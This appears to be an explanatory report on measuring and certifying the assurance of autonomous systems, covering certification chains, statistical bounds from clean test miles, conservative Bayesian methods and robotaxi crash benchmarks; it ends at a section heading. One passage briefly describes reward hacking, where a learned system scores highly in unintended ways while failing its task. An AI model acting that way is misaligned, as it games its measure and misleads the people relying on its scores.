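# Measuring and certifying the assurance of autonomous systems

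## What assurance is, and who tests, certifies and accredits

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, robots that inspect rooms full of radioactive material, and software agents that repair code. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The property is most often safety, but it can also be security or reliability. Regulators want assurance before they allow a machine onto public roads, and insurers and buyers want it before they take on the risk.

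The category of autonomous systems has no sharp boundary. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, defines a system as autonomous if it makes and executes decisions "without full, direct human control". A machine with a human supervisor can therefore still count as autonomous, and the evidence then has to cover the supervisor too.

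Engineers speak of the assurance of a claim about a machine rather than of the machine itself. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) adopts a definition of a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits both the value of some property and the uncertainty about whether the value stays within that limit. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) uses the example of an unmanned aircraft that has to follow a taxiway centreline autonomously. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the nose wheel has strayed from the line. One claim is that this distance stays within a required bound, and the matching measure is the probability that it does. The uncertainty remaining in that measure expresses how much assurance there is. A metric of assurance is therefore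 a number or grade for how strongly the evidence supports a claim, which is different from a measure of how well the aircraft steers.

### Performance, confidence and effort

Suppose three developers each test a self-driving car and count a failure whenever the safety driver has to take the wheel to avoid a collision. The figures are invented.

| Developer | Miles driven | Failures | Observed failure rate | Range for the true rate, at a 95% confidence level |
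|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1 | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 1,800 to 1 per 395,000 miles |
| B | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 8,200 to 1 per 12,300 miles |
| C | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 per 940 to 1 per 1,065 miles |

The ranges come from the standard calculation for rare events, which assumes failures occur independently and at a constant rate. A 95% confidence level means the calculation gives a range that contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

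A and B have the same score, but A's car could be nearly forty times better or more than five times worse than that score. B's cannot be far from it if the assumptions hold. A buyer who needs a car that fails no more than once in 5,000 miles therefore has good grounds to accept B's car but hardly any to accept A's, because a car that failed exactly once per 5,000 miles would have at most one failure in A's short test about 40% of the time.

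A score that rewarded only certainty would rank C first, because C knows its car's failure rate most precisely, even though that car is ten times worse than B's.

The third quantity is effort, which is equal for B and C because they drove the same distance. Effort increases confidence only if it is relevant to the claim. If B's million miles were all on one dry motorway in daylight, they would be poor evidence about driving in a city in the rain, but the arithmetic in the table would be the same. Some established grades deliberately combine effort with the other two quantities. For example, industrial standards give a safety function a safety integrity level, which rises with the harm a failure could cause. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a higher level usually requires more redundancy and more rigorous testing.

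The committee behind that study, convened by the US bodies that advise the government on science, treats risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, so a failure rate alone does not show whether a system is safe. A car that scrapes a bollard once in 10,000 miles is much safer than one that hits a cyclist just as often. A system counts as safe when its risk falls below a tolerable level. That level depends on the setting, so a military aircraft may carry a risk that airline passengers would refuse.

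### Why older methods strain

Conventional safety engineering rests on two kinds of checking. Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements, and validation means showing that those requirements suit how people will use it. Suppose a delivery robot is required to stop for obstacles taller than 20 centimetres. It may pass every test of that requirement and still roll over a sleeping dog, in which case its makers have verified it but failed to validate it. Engineers often organise both activities in a "V-model", which runs from requirements down through design and back up through testing. The aim is to catch mistakes early, when they cost least to fix.

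Both activities need a stated operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is designed to work. For a campus shuttle it might be one loop of road, in daylight, below 15 miles an hour, without snow. Every safety claim about the shuttle depends on those conditions, even if nobody writes them down. Participants in the workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe said that making sure the domain's boundaries are complete and correct was among the main difficulties in assuring inspection robots.

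Components that learn from data disrupt this scheme at its first step, the specification. For ordinary software, engineers write down what each part should do and check the part against that description. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no such description. Its specification, as the National Academies committee puts it, is a set of training examples. That leaves little to verify the network against, and it may have learned a rule that fits the examples by accident. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes an agent that seems to have learned to travel to a goal square on a grid but has actually learned to travel to a green square. Both rules produce the same behaviour as long as the goal stays on the green square.

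Learned components also make errors more often than safety engineers are used to. The National Academies committee compares a 2019 image classifier's 97% accuracy on a standard benchmark with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, since a benchmark image is not equivalent to an hour of driving and one misread frame seldom causes a crash. Still, the gap is wide enough that the committee does not expect existing machine-learning methods to close it alone. It proposes using the surrounding system to compensate. Radar and lidar (laser ranging) could make up for the camera's errors, or a component could reliably report when its output is uncertain so that the vehicle can slow down.

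Autonomous systems are harder to assure in open surroundings. Accuracy on a test set is a fair guide to future accuracy only if future data resemble past data, and Ellis and colleagues warn that relying on it otherwise leads to overconfidence. They separate uncertainty that more data can reduce, such as ignorance of how a sensor behaves in fog, from uncertainty that no amount of data removes, such as the outcome of a fair coin toss. A developer who knows which kind dominates knows whether further testing is worth paying for. However, the developer cannot fully check the most important assumption before deployment, which is that the training data vary in all the ways the world will. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that most existing standards assume engineers can fix the requirements completely before the system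 goes into service. That assumption is poorly suited to a system that keeps learning after deployment.

### The chain of trust behind a wireless speaker

Few buyers could check any of this themselves, so they rely on a chain of organisations to check for them. The chain for a wireless speaker sold in the United States is a simple example. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits the radio energy that such devices may emit, and its *Approval Guide* sets out the following route for products that need certification.

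The maker of a speaker claims that it meets the FCC's rules and has an accredited laboratory test it. The laboratory writes a report, which the maker files with a certification body, a separate organisation. The certification body reviews the evidence, decides whether the speaker meets the rules and, if it does, issues a grant of certification. Accreditation bodies assess whether the laboratory and the certification body are competent. The FCC recognises organisations that have passed these assessments and relies on their results. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), 39 certification bodies had this recognition, 23 of them in the United States. Laboratories must be reassessed at least every two years, and certification bodies must test samples of products they have already approved.

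Conformity assessment is any procedure, such as testing, inspection or certification, that shows whether stated requirements are met. NIST, the US standards institute, classifies the parties by their interest in the product. The first party makes it, the second buys it, and the third is independent of both. StandardsPortal's *conformity assessment approaches* defines certification as a third party's statement about a product, process or person, and accreditation as a third party's statement about an assessor's competence. For some equipment, the FCC accepts the supplier's own declaration of conformity instead of certification. The supplier must still test the equipment, but may use an unaccredited laboratory.

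Each organisation vouches for something narrow. The laboratory vouches for its readings from the units it tested, and the certifier for its judgement that the readings and the paperwork satisfy the rules. The accreditor vouches that the laboratory knows how to take such readings and that the certifier knows how to judge them, but it does not assess the speaker itself. Accreditors in this scheme also do not assess national security or the other questions of trustworthiness that the FCC took up in 2026.

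An accredited laboratory can still issue unreliable reports, because accreditation assesses whether it is able to test properly, not whether it does so every time. SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, was accredited by an American body and had supported roughly 300 applications since the FCC recognised it in 2021. In March 2026 FCC staff noticed identical test data in its reports on different products. The laboratory did not dispute the finding, named other products whose reports had the same problem and blamed poor internal review. In the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), staff tentatively counted 33 incorrect or falsified reports. The FCC opened a similar proceeding against a Shenzhen laboratory in July.

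Evertiq's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) reports that the commission went further in October. From December 2028 it will bar laboratories and certifiers in countries, including China, that deny equal treatment to American ones. This rule gives the regulator assessors it can more easily compel to answer questions, but it doesn't address careless laboratories in countries that do reciprocate.

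### The problem as researchers stated it in 2020

Radio emissions are easy to test because the limit is a number, an instrument can measure the emissions, and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement. Most of that was missing for autonomous systems when the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps computer scientists set research agendas, held three workshops on their assurance in 2019 and 2020. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Assured Autonomy* and found it unclear even how to establish the specifications against which to certify such a system.

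On one view, assurance depends on context and nobody can provide it once and for all. An argument that a system is safe holds only for the surroundings, faults and attackers considered in making it. Whoever makes the argument should therefore state what it does and does not guarantee, and how far the conclusion would still hold if those conditions changed. This hardly matters for a speaker, whose emissions are much the same in any kitchen, but a delivery drone that moves from farmland to a city needs a new argument.

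Researchers also lacked ways to measure progress because the challenges were so many and so entangled, and the report called for new benchmarks, testbeds and a catalogue of existing capabilities. In 2024 the British regulators' workshop still listed the availability of suitable benchmarks and standards as a difficulty. In 2025 the National Academies committee judged that general performance metrics are not usually enough to evaluate safety, and asked for research on metrics tied to particular scenarios and tasks.

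In the report's best-known passage, Topcu and colleagues describe a "chicken-or-egg dilemma". Developers need proper assurance before they deploy a system at scale, but they cannot complete that assurance until they have deployed it at scale, because some situations arise only when many machines meet many people over a long time. Topcu and colleagues suggested that regulators might resolve this by taking calculated risks. They also proposed that engineers replace "design, verify, and deploy" with provisional verification, followed by continual rechecking of the assumptions. This is sensible, but regulators still need a metric to calculate the risk, for example when deciding whether to expand a deployment from fifty vehicles to five thousand.

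### What to ask of a metric

Developer B's figure, one failure per 10,000 miles over a million miles, will do as a trial candidate.

B's figure supports a claim about how often a safety driver had to step in on the roads B chose. It is not evidence about the risk of a hacker taking over the steering, and it supports a claim about injuries only with a further argument about how interventions relate to injuries. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a similar check for sorting out the meanings of *anquan*, a Chinese word that covers both safety and security. Writers who use the word should specify what they are claiming, which system the claim covers, what kind of risk it concerns and what evidence supports it.

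B has to assume that the software stayed the same throughout the million miles, that future roads will resemble those already driven, and that one failure did not make another more likely. An outsider can check from B's records whether the software changed, but can only predict whether future roads will be similar.

Chance and colleagues want metrics that allow objective and comparable judgements. Two assessors reading the same odometer will agree on the mileage, but they may disagree on which interventions avoided a collision and which came from a nervous driver. If one counts 100 failures and the other 60, the rate moves from one per 10,000 miles to about one per 16,700, which is outside the statistical range in the table. A disagreement over definitions can therefore change the rate by more than the uncertainty that the formula expresses.

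B could game the figure by sending the car down quiet roads or telling safety drivers to wait a little longer before they take over. The figure would improve even though the car had not changed. Topcu and colleagues worried that liability waivers might encourage developers to game compliance with safety standards in a similar way. A learned system can also game a measure without anyone being dishonest. Ellis and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, often while failing at the task. The FCC accuses SLG-CPC of something cruder, submitting one product's results as another's.

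## Failure rates: how much testing supports a bound

Developer B could estimate its failure rate closely because its car failed a hundred times. Deaths are far rarer than interventions, and a developer preparing to launch a driverless car will usually have none on record. A record without deaths supports an upper limit, or bound, on the death rate, though it does not show that the rate is zero. The bound tightens as the car drives more miles without a death.

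### The bound from a clean record

Suppose the car fails at a constant rate of r per mile and each mile is an independent trial. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − r)^n, which for small r is almost exactly exp(−rn). A tester who wants a confidence level C looks for the rate at which a clean record would have had a chance of only 1 − C:

exp(−rn) = 1 − C, so r = −ln(1 − C) / n

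A clean record would have been even less likely at any higher failure rate. The tester therefore claims, with confidence C, that the true rate is below −ln(1 − C)/n, where n is the number of clean miles. A car with a higher rate has at most a 1 − C chance of driving n miles without a failure. At 95% confidence the numerator is 2.996, so the bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean miles. For example, 30,000 clean miles support a bound of one failure per 10,000 miles.

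In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

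If one person dies during the test, the tester must use the probability of at most one failure, exp(−rn)(1 + rn). That probability falls to 5% when rn reaches 4.74. At the human death rate, this takes 435 million miles, or about 20 years of driving for the same hundred cars. A second death raises the distance to 578 million miles.

These figures hold only if the tester fixes the plan in advance. Suppose a developer plans to stop at 275 million miles but records one death, and so continues to 435 million to try to pass under the rule that allows one death. With this approach, a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass 7.6% of the time, not 5%. An assessor who sees only the final mileage and death count cannot tell which plan the developer followed.

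Cars safer than human drivers also often fail the test. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and even a car ten times as safe fails about one time in four. Showing that a car is better than human drivers by a given margin takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that developers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years with their hundred cars.

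The rates of less severe events are much easier to bound. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury is enough to show that a car's rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash is enough for reported crashes. By the time of the report, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes. A developer might therefore learn something about crash rates before launch, but very little about death rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone, and that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

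### One failure per billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before car makers did. An often-quoted requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same formula, supporting that bound at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of testing on a single machine.

The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about one chance in ten of suffering such a failure over 30 years, and the equipment is only one of many critical systems on board. Their figure implies about 100 million flying hours over the life of the fleet, so the test would have to run for thirty times as many hours as the fleet would fly.

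In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA examined an even stricter case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of such a system would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

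They also examined whether testers could establish the bound faster by repairing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement with a reliability growth model. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. But a flight control system that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure chance of about 3 in a thousand trillion per input. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach it, and the last of those would take about 340,000 years to appear.

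Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Repairs remove these early and leave faults that take ever longer to find. In test data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing improved the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Data on some other large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester would be unlikely to find any particular one of these faults, but together they can still make a system unreliable.

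Engineers usually handle unreliable hardware with redundancy, and they have tried it for software too. Three teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, people solving the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same hard places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Testing cannot confirm independence at the low failure rates that matter. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show none, yet the system would be hundreds of times worse than calculated by assuming independence.

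Butler and Finelli say enough testing may be feasible only for a system that rarely receives an input and can be tested quickly. If inputs arrive once a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, their million years of testing would take 16 days. That could suit some emergency shutdown systems but not a car, which has to make decisions many times a second.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their result and objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone could claim, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment was sound and whether the program that judged the answers could be trusted. According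 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top integrity level but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Where the assumptions break

Like developer B's figure, all of these calculations depend on three assumptions: the trials are independent, the test represents later use, and the system does not change. Each assumption is doubtful for software that learns and receives frequent updates.

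Test miles are not independent when many vehicles share a weakness and meet its trigger together. Suppose a fleet's perception network cannot cope with freezing fog, which occurs on one day in a thousand. The cars are safe on other days, but in the fog they kill someone about every 9,200 miles. Averaged over all days, their death rate is ten times the human one. If the fleet is large enough to drive 275 million miles in a single month, it has a 97% chance of meeting no fog and passing. If the miles were independent, a fleet with that death rate would pass about once in ten trillion attempts. The month provides only thirty independent trials, one for each day, however many miles the fleet drives.

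Test conditions may also differ from conditions in use. Suppose a developer does 90% of those 275 million clean miles on motorways and then sells the car as a city taxi. Only 27.5 million of the miles were in cities, so the bound for city driving is ten times the human death rate. An assessor can make that correction only for differences that somebody has recorded and thought relevant. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that software is reliable only with respect to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on a program so as to convert its reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Learned components make the conversion harder because a network, like the agent that went to the green square, may be relying on an accidental regularity of the test roads.

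Software updates weaken these calculations the most. If the hundred RAND cars received new software every six weeks, they would cover about 2.5 million miles between releases. Those miles alone could support a bound of only 119 deaths per 100 million miles for each version, more than a hundred times the human rate. To count the earlier miles as well, the developer needs an argument that the new version is no worse than the old one. A bad repair can do any amount of harm, and a clean record from before the repair is no evidence that the repair was good.

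The argument for still treating the failure rate as constant is that a simple, conventionally verified subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop might keep the overall rate steady while the learned driving software changes. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, offer this only as a first approximation, because every update also changes which emergencies the subsystem has to handle.

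Developers can instead study the trend across versions. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of public data on Waymo's disengagements, when control passes from the software to the human driver. After they corrected the models for past errors, the forecasts were good enough to help plan road tests. But the researchers advise against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. Nervous drivers take over needlessly, and some dangerous moments pass unnoticed because nothing comes of them. Better software may also make the human supervisor slower to react. Even with perfect records, a downward trend across past versions does not guarantee that the version about to carry passengers is an improvement.

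### Starting from partial beliefs

Bayesian inference uses what an assessor knew before the test began, which the classical bound ignores. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, called a prior distribution, and then shifts probability towards the rates that best explain the test results. The details of the prior hardly matter when the test produces many failures, but they can determine the answer when it produces none. Few assessors could defend a complete prior distribution over rates as low as one in a billion.

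Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support. Its developers first applied it to equipment such as nuclear protection systems. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to cars in 2019 and extended it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

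Suppose the assessor states only that the failure rate has probability t of being at most e, the engineers' target. The developer wants to claim a looser bound, b > e. The car then drives n miles without a failure. A car with failure rate r would do so with probability exp(−rn), so the assessor weights the prior probability of each possible rate by that figure.

To find the least favourable prior, imagine an opponent who may place the probability anywhere that respects the stated belief. The share t has to go on rates of e or below, all of which satisfy the claim. The opponent wants these rates to explain the clean record as badly as possible, and so puts the whole share at e, the highest rate allowed. The remaining 1 − t can go on any rate above e. Placing any of it between e and b would help the developer, since those rates also satisfy the claim. The opponent therefore puts it just above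 b, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as it can be. The Bayesian confidence in the claim is then:

t·exp(−en) / [t·exp(−en) + (1 − t)·exp(−bn)]

No other prior that fits the belief gives a lower figure. Setting the result to 95% and solving for the distance gives:

n = ln[19(1 − t)/t] / (b − e)

Now take b as the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and e as a tenth of that.

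| Prior confidence t that the rate is at most e | Clean miles for 95% Bayesian confidence in b |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 524 million |
| 0.5 | 300 million |
| 0.8 | 159 million |
| 0.9 | 76 million |
| 0.95 | none |

The classical test needs 275 million miles, so the conservative method requires less driving only if the assessor starts out more than about 56% confident. In the last row, the assessor is already 95% sure that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, and is therefore at least 95% sure that it is no worse than they are before any test driving. Even at t = 0.9, most of the assurance comes from the assessor's prior confidence, because 76 million miles of driving only raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1.

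Zhao and colleagues set the engineering goal at a hundredth of the human death rate and found that 69 million miles suffice at t = 0.9, compared with 476 million at t = 0.1. Making the goal ten times stricter changes the required distance by only about a tenth, while lowering t from 0.9 to 0.1 multiplies it by about seven. Their method is more practical for machines with less strict reliability targets. For example, suppose an assessor has 90% prior confidence that an industrial or agricultural vehicle meets a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles. Showing that it fails no more than once in 1,000 miles then takes fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the classical test.

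Under the stated belief, no amount of clean driving will support a bound below e, because the assessor has expressed no view about rates lower than e and the opponent can put the whole share t exactly at e. Bounds only slightly above e take a lot of driving to support. In the example with e at a tenth of the human death rate, a bound 20% looser than e would take 3.4 billion miles at t = 0.9, against 2.3 billion for the classical test.

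### Where the prior confidence could come from

The result depends heavily on t, so an outsider should want to know where t comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similarly built and verified systems that proved free of dangerous faults after long service. The assessor would then lower that fraction somewhat to allow for doubts about the data, and might raise it again after a long run of simulated driving without failures. They think the strongest case would come from the simple safety subsystem, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add structured interviews with experts as another source, which nuclear risk assessors have used where measurements were scarce.

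The historical fraction is hard to obtain. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry did not collect such evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false. Learned driving software also has few predecessors with long service records. A figure of 0.9 for a car ten times safer than human drivers is therefore a strong opinion until someone produces the history to support it. Zhao and colleagues concede this for the very low rates they use as examples, and say that how to support such beliefs still needs investigation. A careful assessor would at least repeat the calculation with several values of t, and be wary if the decision changes between t = 0.8 and t = 0.9.

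The 95% here is the assessor's probability that this particular car meets the bound, whereas the classical 95% means that a car worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Suppose a regulator receives 100 designs, of which 10 have a tenth of the human death rate and 90 are just worse than human drivers. Each drives 275 million miles and passes if it has no deaths. Four or five of the 90 worse designs will pass by luck, along with about seven of the 10 good ones. Only about 62% of the designs that passed are then at least as safe as human drivers, although all of them passed at a 95% confidence level. A Bayesian assessor who knew the original mix would give each passing design about a 62% probability of meeting the bound.

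This is an advantage if the mixture is known. Otherwise, two assessors with the same driving logs can reach different figures without either making an error. A regulator who wants comparable results across companies may therefore prefer the classical test, or may itself set t for a whole class of designs.

A death raises the conservative requirement far more than the classical one. The opponent moves the share t from e to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, because a death would be very unlikely with an almost perfect car. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in a thousand trillion miles, on the grounds that tyres and engines sometimes fail catastrophically however good the software is. With that floor and t = 0.9, a single death raises the required distance in the example from 76 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical requirement rises from 275 million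 to 435 million. Nobody can measure the floor directly, but setting it a thousand times higher reduces the conservative requirement by more than 600 million miles, to about 920 million.

The method is conservative only for the quantity the assessor chose. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior least favourable to a bound on the failure rate is not the least favourable for the average failure rate. An assessor who reuses the first prior to estimate the average gets an answer that is too optimistic, even if the cautious beliefs behind it are the same.

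### Expanding a fleet in stages

None of these distances is practical for a small test fleet, which brings back the chicken-or-egg dilemma that Topcu and colleagues described. In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed confidence bootstrapping to address this dilemma. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the operator deploys vehicles in stages. Before each stage, the operator uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower limit on the chance of operating without a failure for a stated future period. The operator deploys few vehicles at first, when there is little evidence, and safe operation then improves the prediction for the next stage.

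In a simplified calculation, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the car has no fault that could cause a death, and has no opinion about the rate of deaths if there is such a fault. The calculation then assumes the worst-case rate, which is low enough to make the clean record plausible but high enough to make a death in the next stage a serious risk. The result depends only on how long the next stage is compared with the clean record so far.

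| Next stage, as a multiple of the clean miles so far | Highest chance of at least one failure in that stage |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 7.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% |

After a million clean miles, an operator's risk over the next million is at most 2.6%, and after ten million clean miles it is at most 0.4%. If the operator instead expands from fifty vehicles to five thousand and runs both fleets for the same length of time, the second stage covers a hundred times as many miles as the first, and the clean record removes almost none of the original 10% doubt.

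This needs much less evidence than a bound on the lifetime death rate because it covers only the next period. A regulator could use it to decide how large an expansion to allow. The weak point is again the starting belief. With no confidence at all that the car is free of dangerous faults, the opponent can make a failure in the next stage look almost certain, however small the stage. The calculation also assumes that the cars in the next stage run the same software in the same kind of place, but operators usually want to expand into new cities.

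### Logs that omit the type of failure

A fleet will eventually have a failure, and its operator will want to know how much failure-free driving would restore the earlier confidence. Zhao and colleagues considered a company that attributes a death to bad luck and asks permission to continue. With their goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, the extra distance needed levels off at about 9.2 billion miles for a car that already had an extremely long failure-free record. In August 2026 Salako and Muhammad showed that this kind of calculation can give a figure that is far too low if the log does not record the type of failure.

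Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor inside a car. Each time the driving software proposes a manoeuvre, the monitor either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). Before looking at the logs, the assessor is 90% confident that the two kinds of failure together occur no more than 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions. The monitor then makes enough correct decisions in a row to support some bound on the failure probability at 95% Bayesian confidence, and fails once. They calculate how many more correct decisions would restore 95% confidence in the same bound.

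They compare assessors who know the type of the failure with assessors who know only that one occurred. They also vary the belief about the best monitor that anyone could build. The weaker version is that the sum of the two failure probabilities cannot fall below some tiny floor. The stronger version is that each probability has its own floor, which in the example is one in a thousand trillion decisions.

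As long as the monitor has not failed, all the assessors need the same number of correct decisions, and the missing detail does no harm. After one failure their answers separate. For a monitor that had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed, the figures are roughly these:

| Failure type in the log | Belief about the best possible monitor | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
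| Not recorded | Either version | 9 billion |
| Recorded | Each type has a floor | 10 trillion |
| Recorded | Only the total has a floor | No number is enough |

At ten decisions a second, 9 billion would take one car 29 years, and 10 trillion would take it almost 32,000.

The difference comes from what the imaginary opponent can do with the share of probability reserved for good monitors. The opponent wants both the long clean run and the one failure in the log to be unlikely for a good monitor. Without failure types, a failure rate near the top of the permitted range makes the clean run unlikely but the single failure unsurprising. If the log shows that the failure was a false negative, the opponent can make both unlikely by supposing that a good monitor produces false positives as often as the belief permits and false negatives almost never. If the belief sets a minimum only for the total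 failure rate, the opponent can suppose that a good monitor never produces false negatives. One false negative then rules out every good monitor, and the assessor's confidence drops to zero permanently.

The assessor with the less detailed log used the least favourable prior, yet still requires a thousand times too few decisions. The calculation is guaranteed to be cautious only for the evidence and statistical model used in it, and leaving out a relevant detail changes both. The example is synthetic and its exact figures depend on the floors, but the gap is not very sensitive to them. If each floor were a thousand times higher, the monitor would still need more than five trillion further decisions.

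When existing logs omit the types of some failures, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and report the lowest. Two failures of unknown type give three cases to check: two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. This keeps the claim conservative but lowers the reported confidence, so it is better to record the type when the failure happens, where possible. This can be difficult for false positives, because when a car brakes and comes to no harm, there is no direct evidence of what would have happened if it had kept going. Somebody has to reconstruct that from a model, and the confidence calculation assumes the resulting label is correct.

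They also tested the assumption that successive decisions are independent, using a model in which one outcome can affect the next. If an assessor has even a little doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises at first as the clean run grows, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run may mean that the monitor is reliable, but it may also mean that conditions stayed easy for a long time. Past a certain length, the second explanation becomes more convincing in the worst case.

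## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Developer B could improve its failure rate just by choosing quiet roads. Comparing its car with people who drive the same streets partly corrects for this. The comparison needs a human benchmark, which is the rate at which ordinary drivers crash in the same places, on the same kinds of road and with the same severity:

relative crash rate = (driverless vehicles in crashes / driverless miles) ÷ (human-driven vehicles in crashes / human miles)

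A result of 0.2 means 80% fewer crashes per mile. Waymo, a taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat and publishes their mileage. Other American operators publish little or no mileage data. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo.

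### Building the human benchmark

Analysts take human crashes from police records and human mileage from government traffic estimates. They have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's record lists each of its own vehicles that crashed. Waymo illustrates the difference with national figures for 2022, when American drivers had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the crash rate of 1.9 would make the fleet look about 75% worse than it was.

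Human drivers also do not report many of their crashes to the police, while driverless operators must report theirs to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo now reports would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the rate for serious injuries, so its human benchmark for them is probably slightly too low.

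Location can matter just as much. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. A robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five, because people would crash that often on its mix of streets. If it crashes three times per million miles, it crashes 40% less often than people would, although the unadjusted comparison shows no difference. Waymo weights its benchmark this way and leaves out motorways. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

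Both sides of the comparison include crashes regardless of fault. Police records count the drivers who were hit as well as those who hit them, so removing blameless crashes from only the fleet's record would bias the result. Waymo's count therefore includes many crashes caused by other drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. The article relied on Waymo's own crash reports, so these descriptions come from an interested party.

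### Three serious crashes against 58 expected

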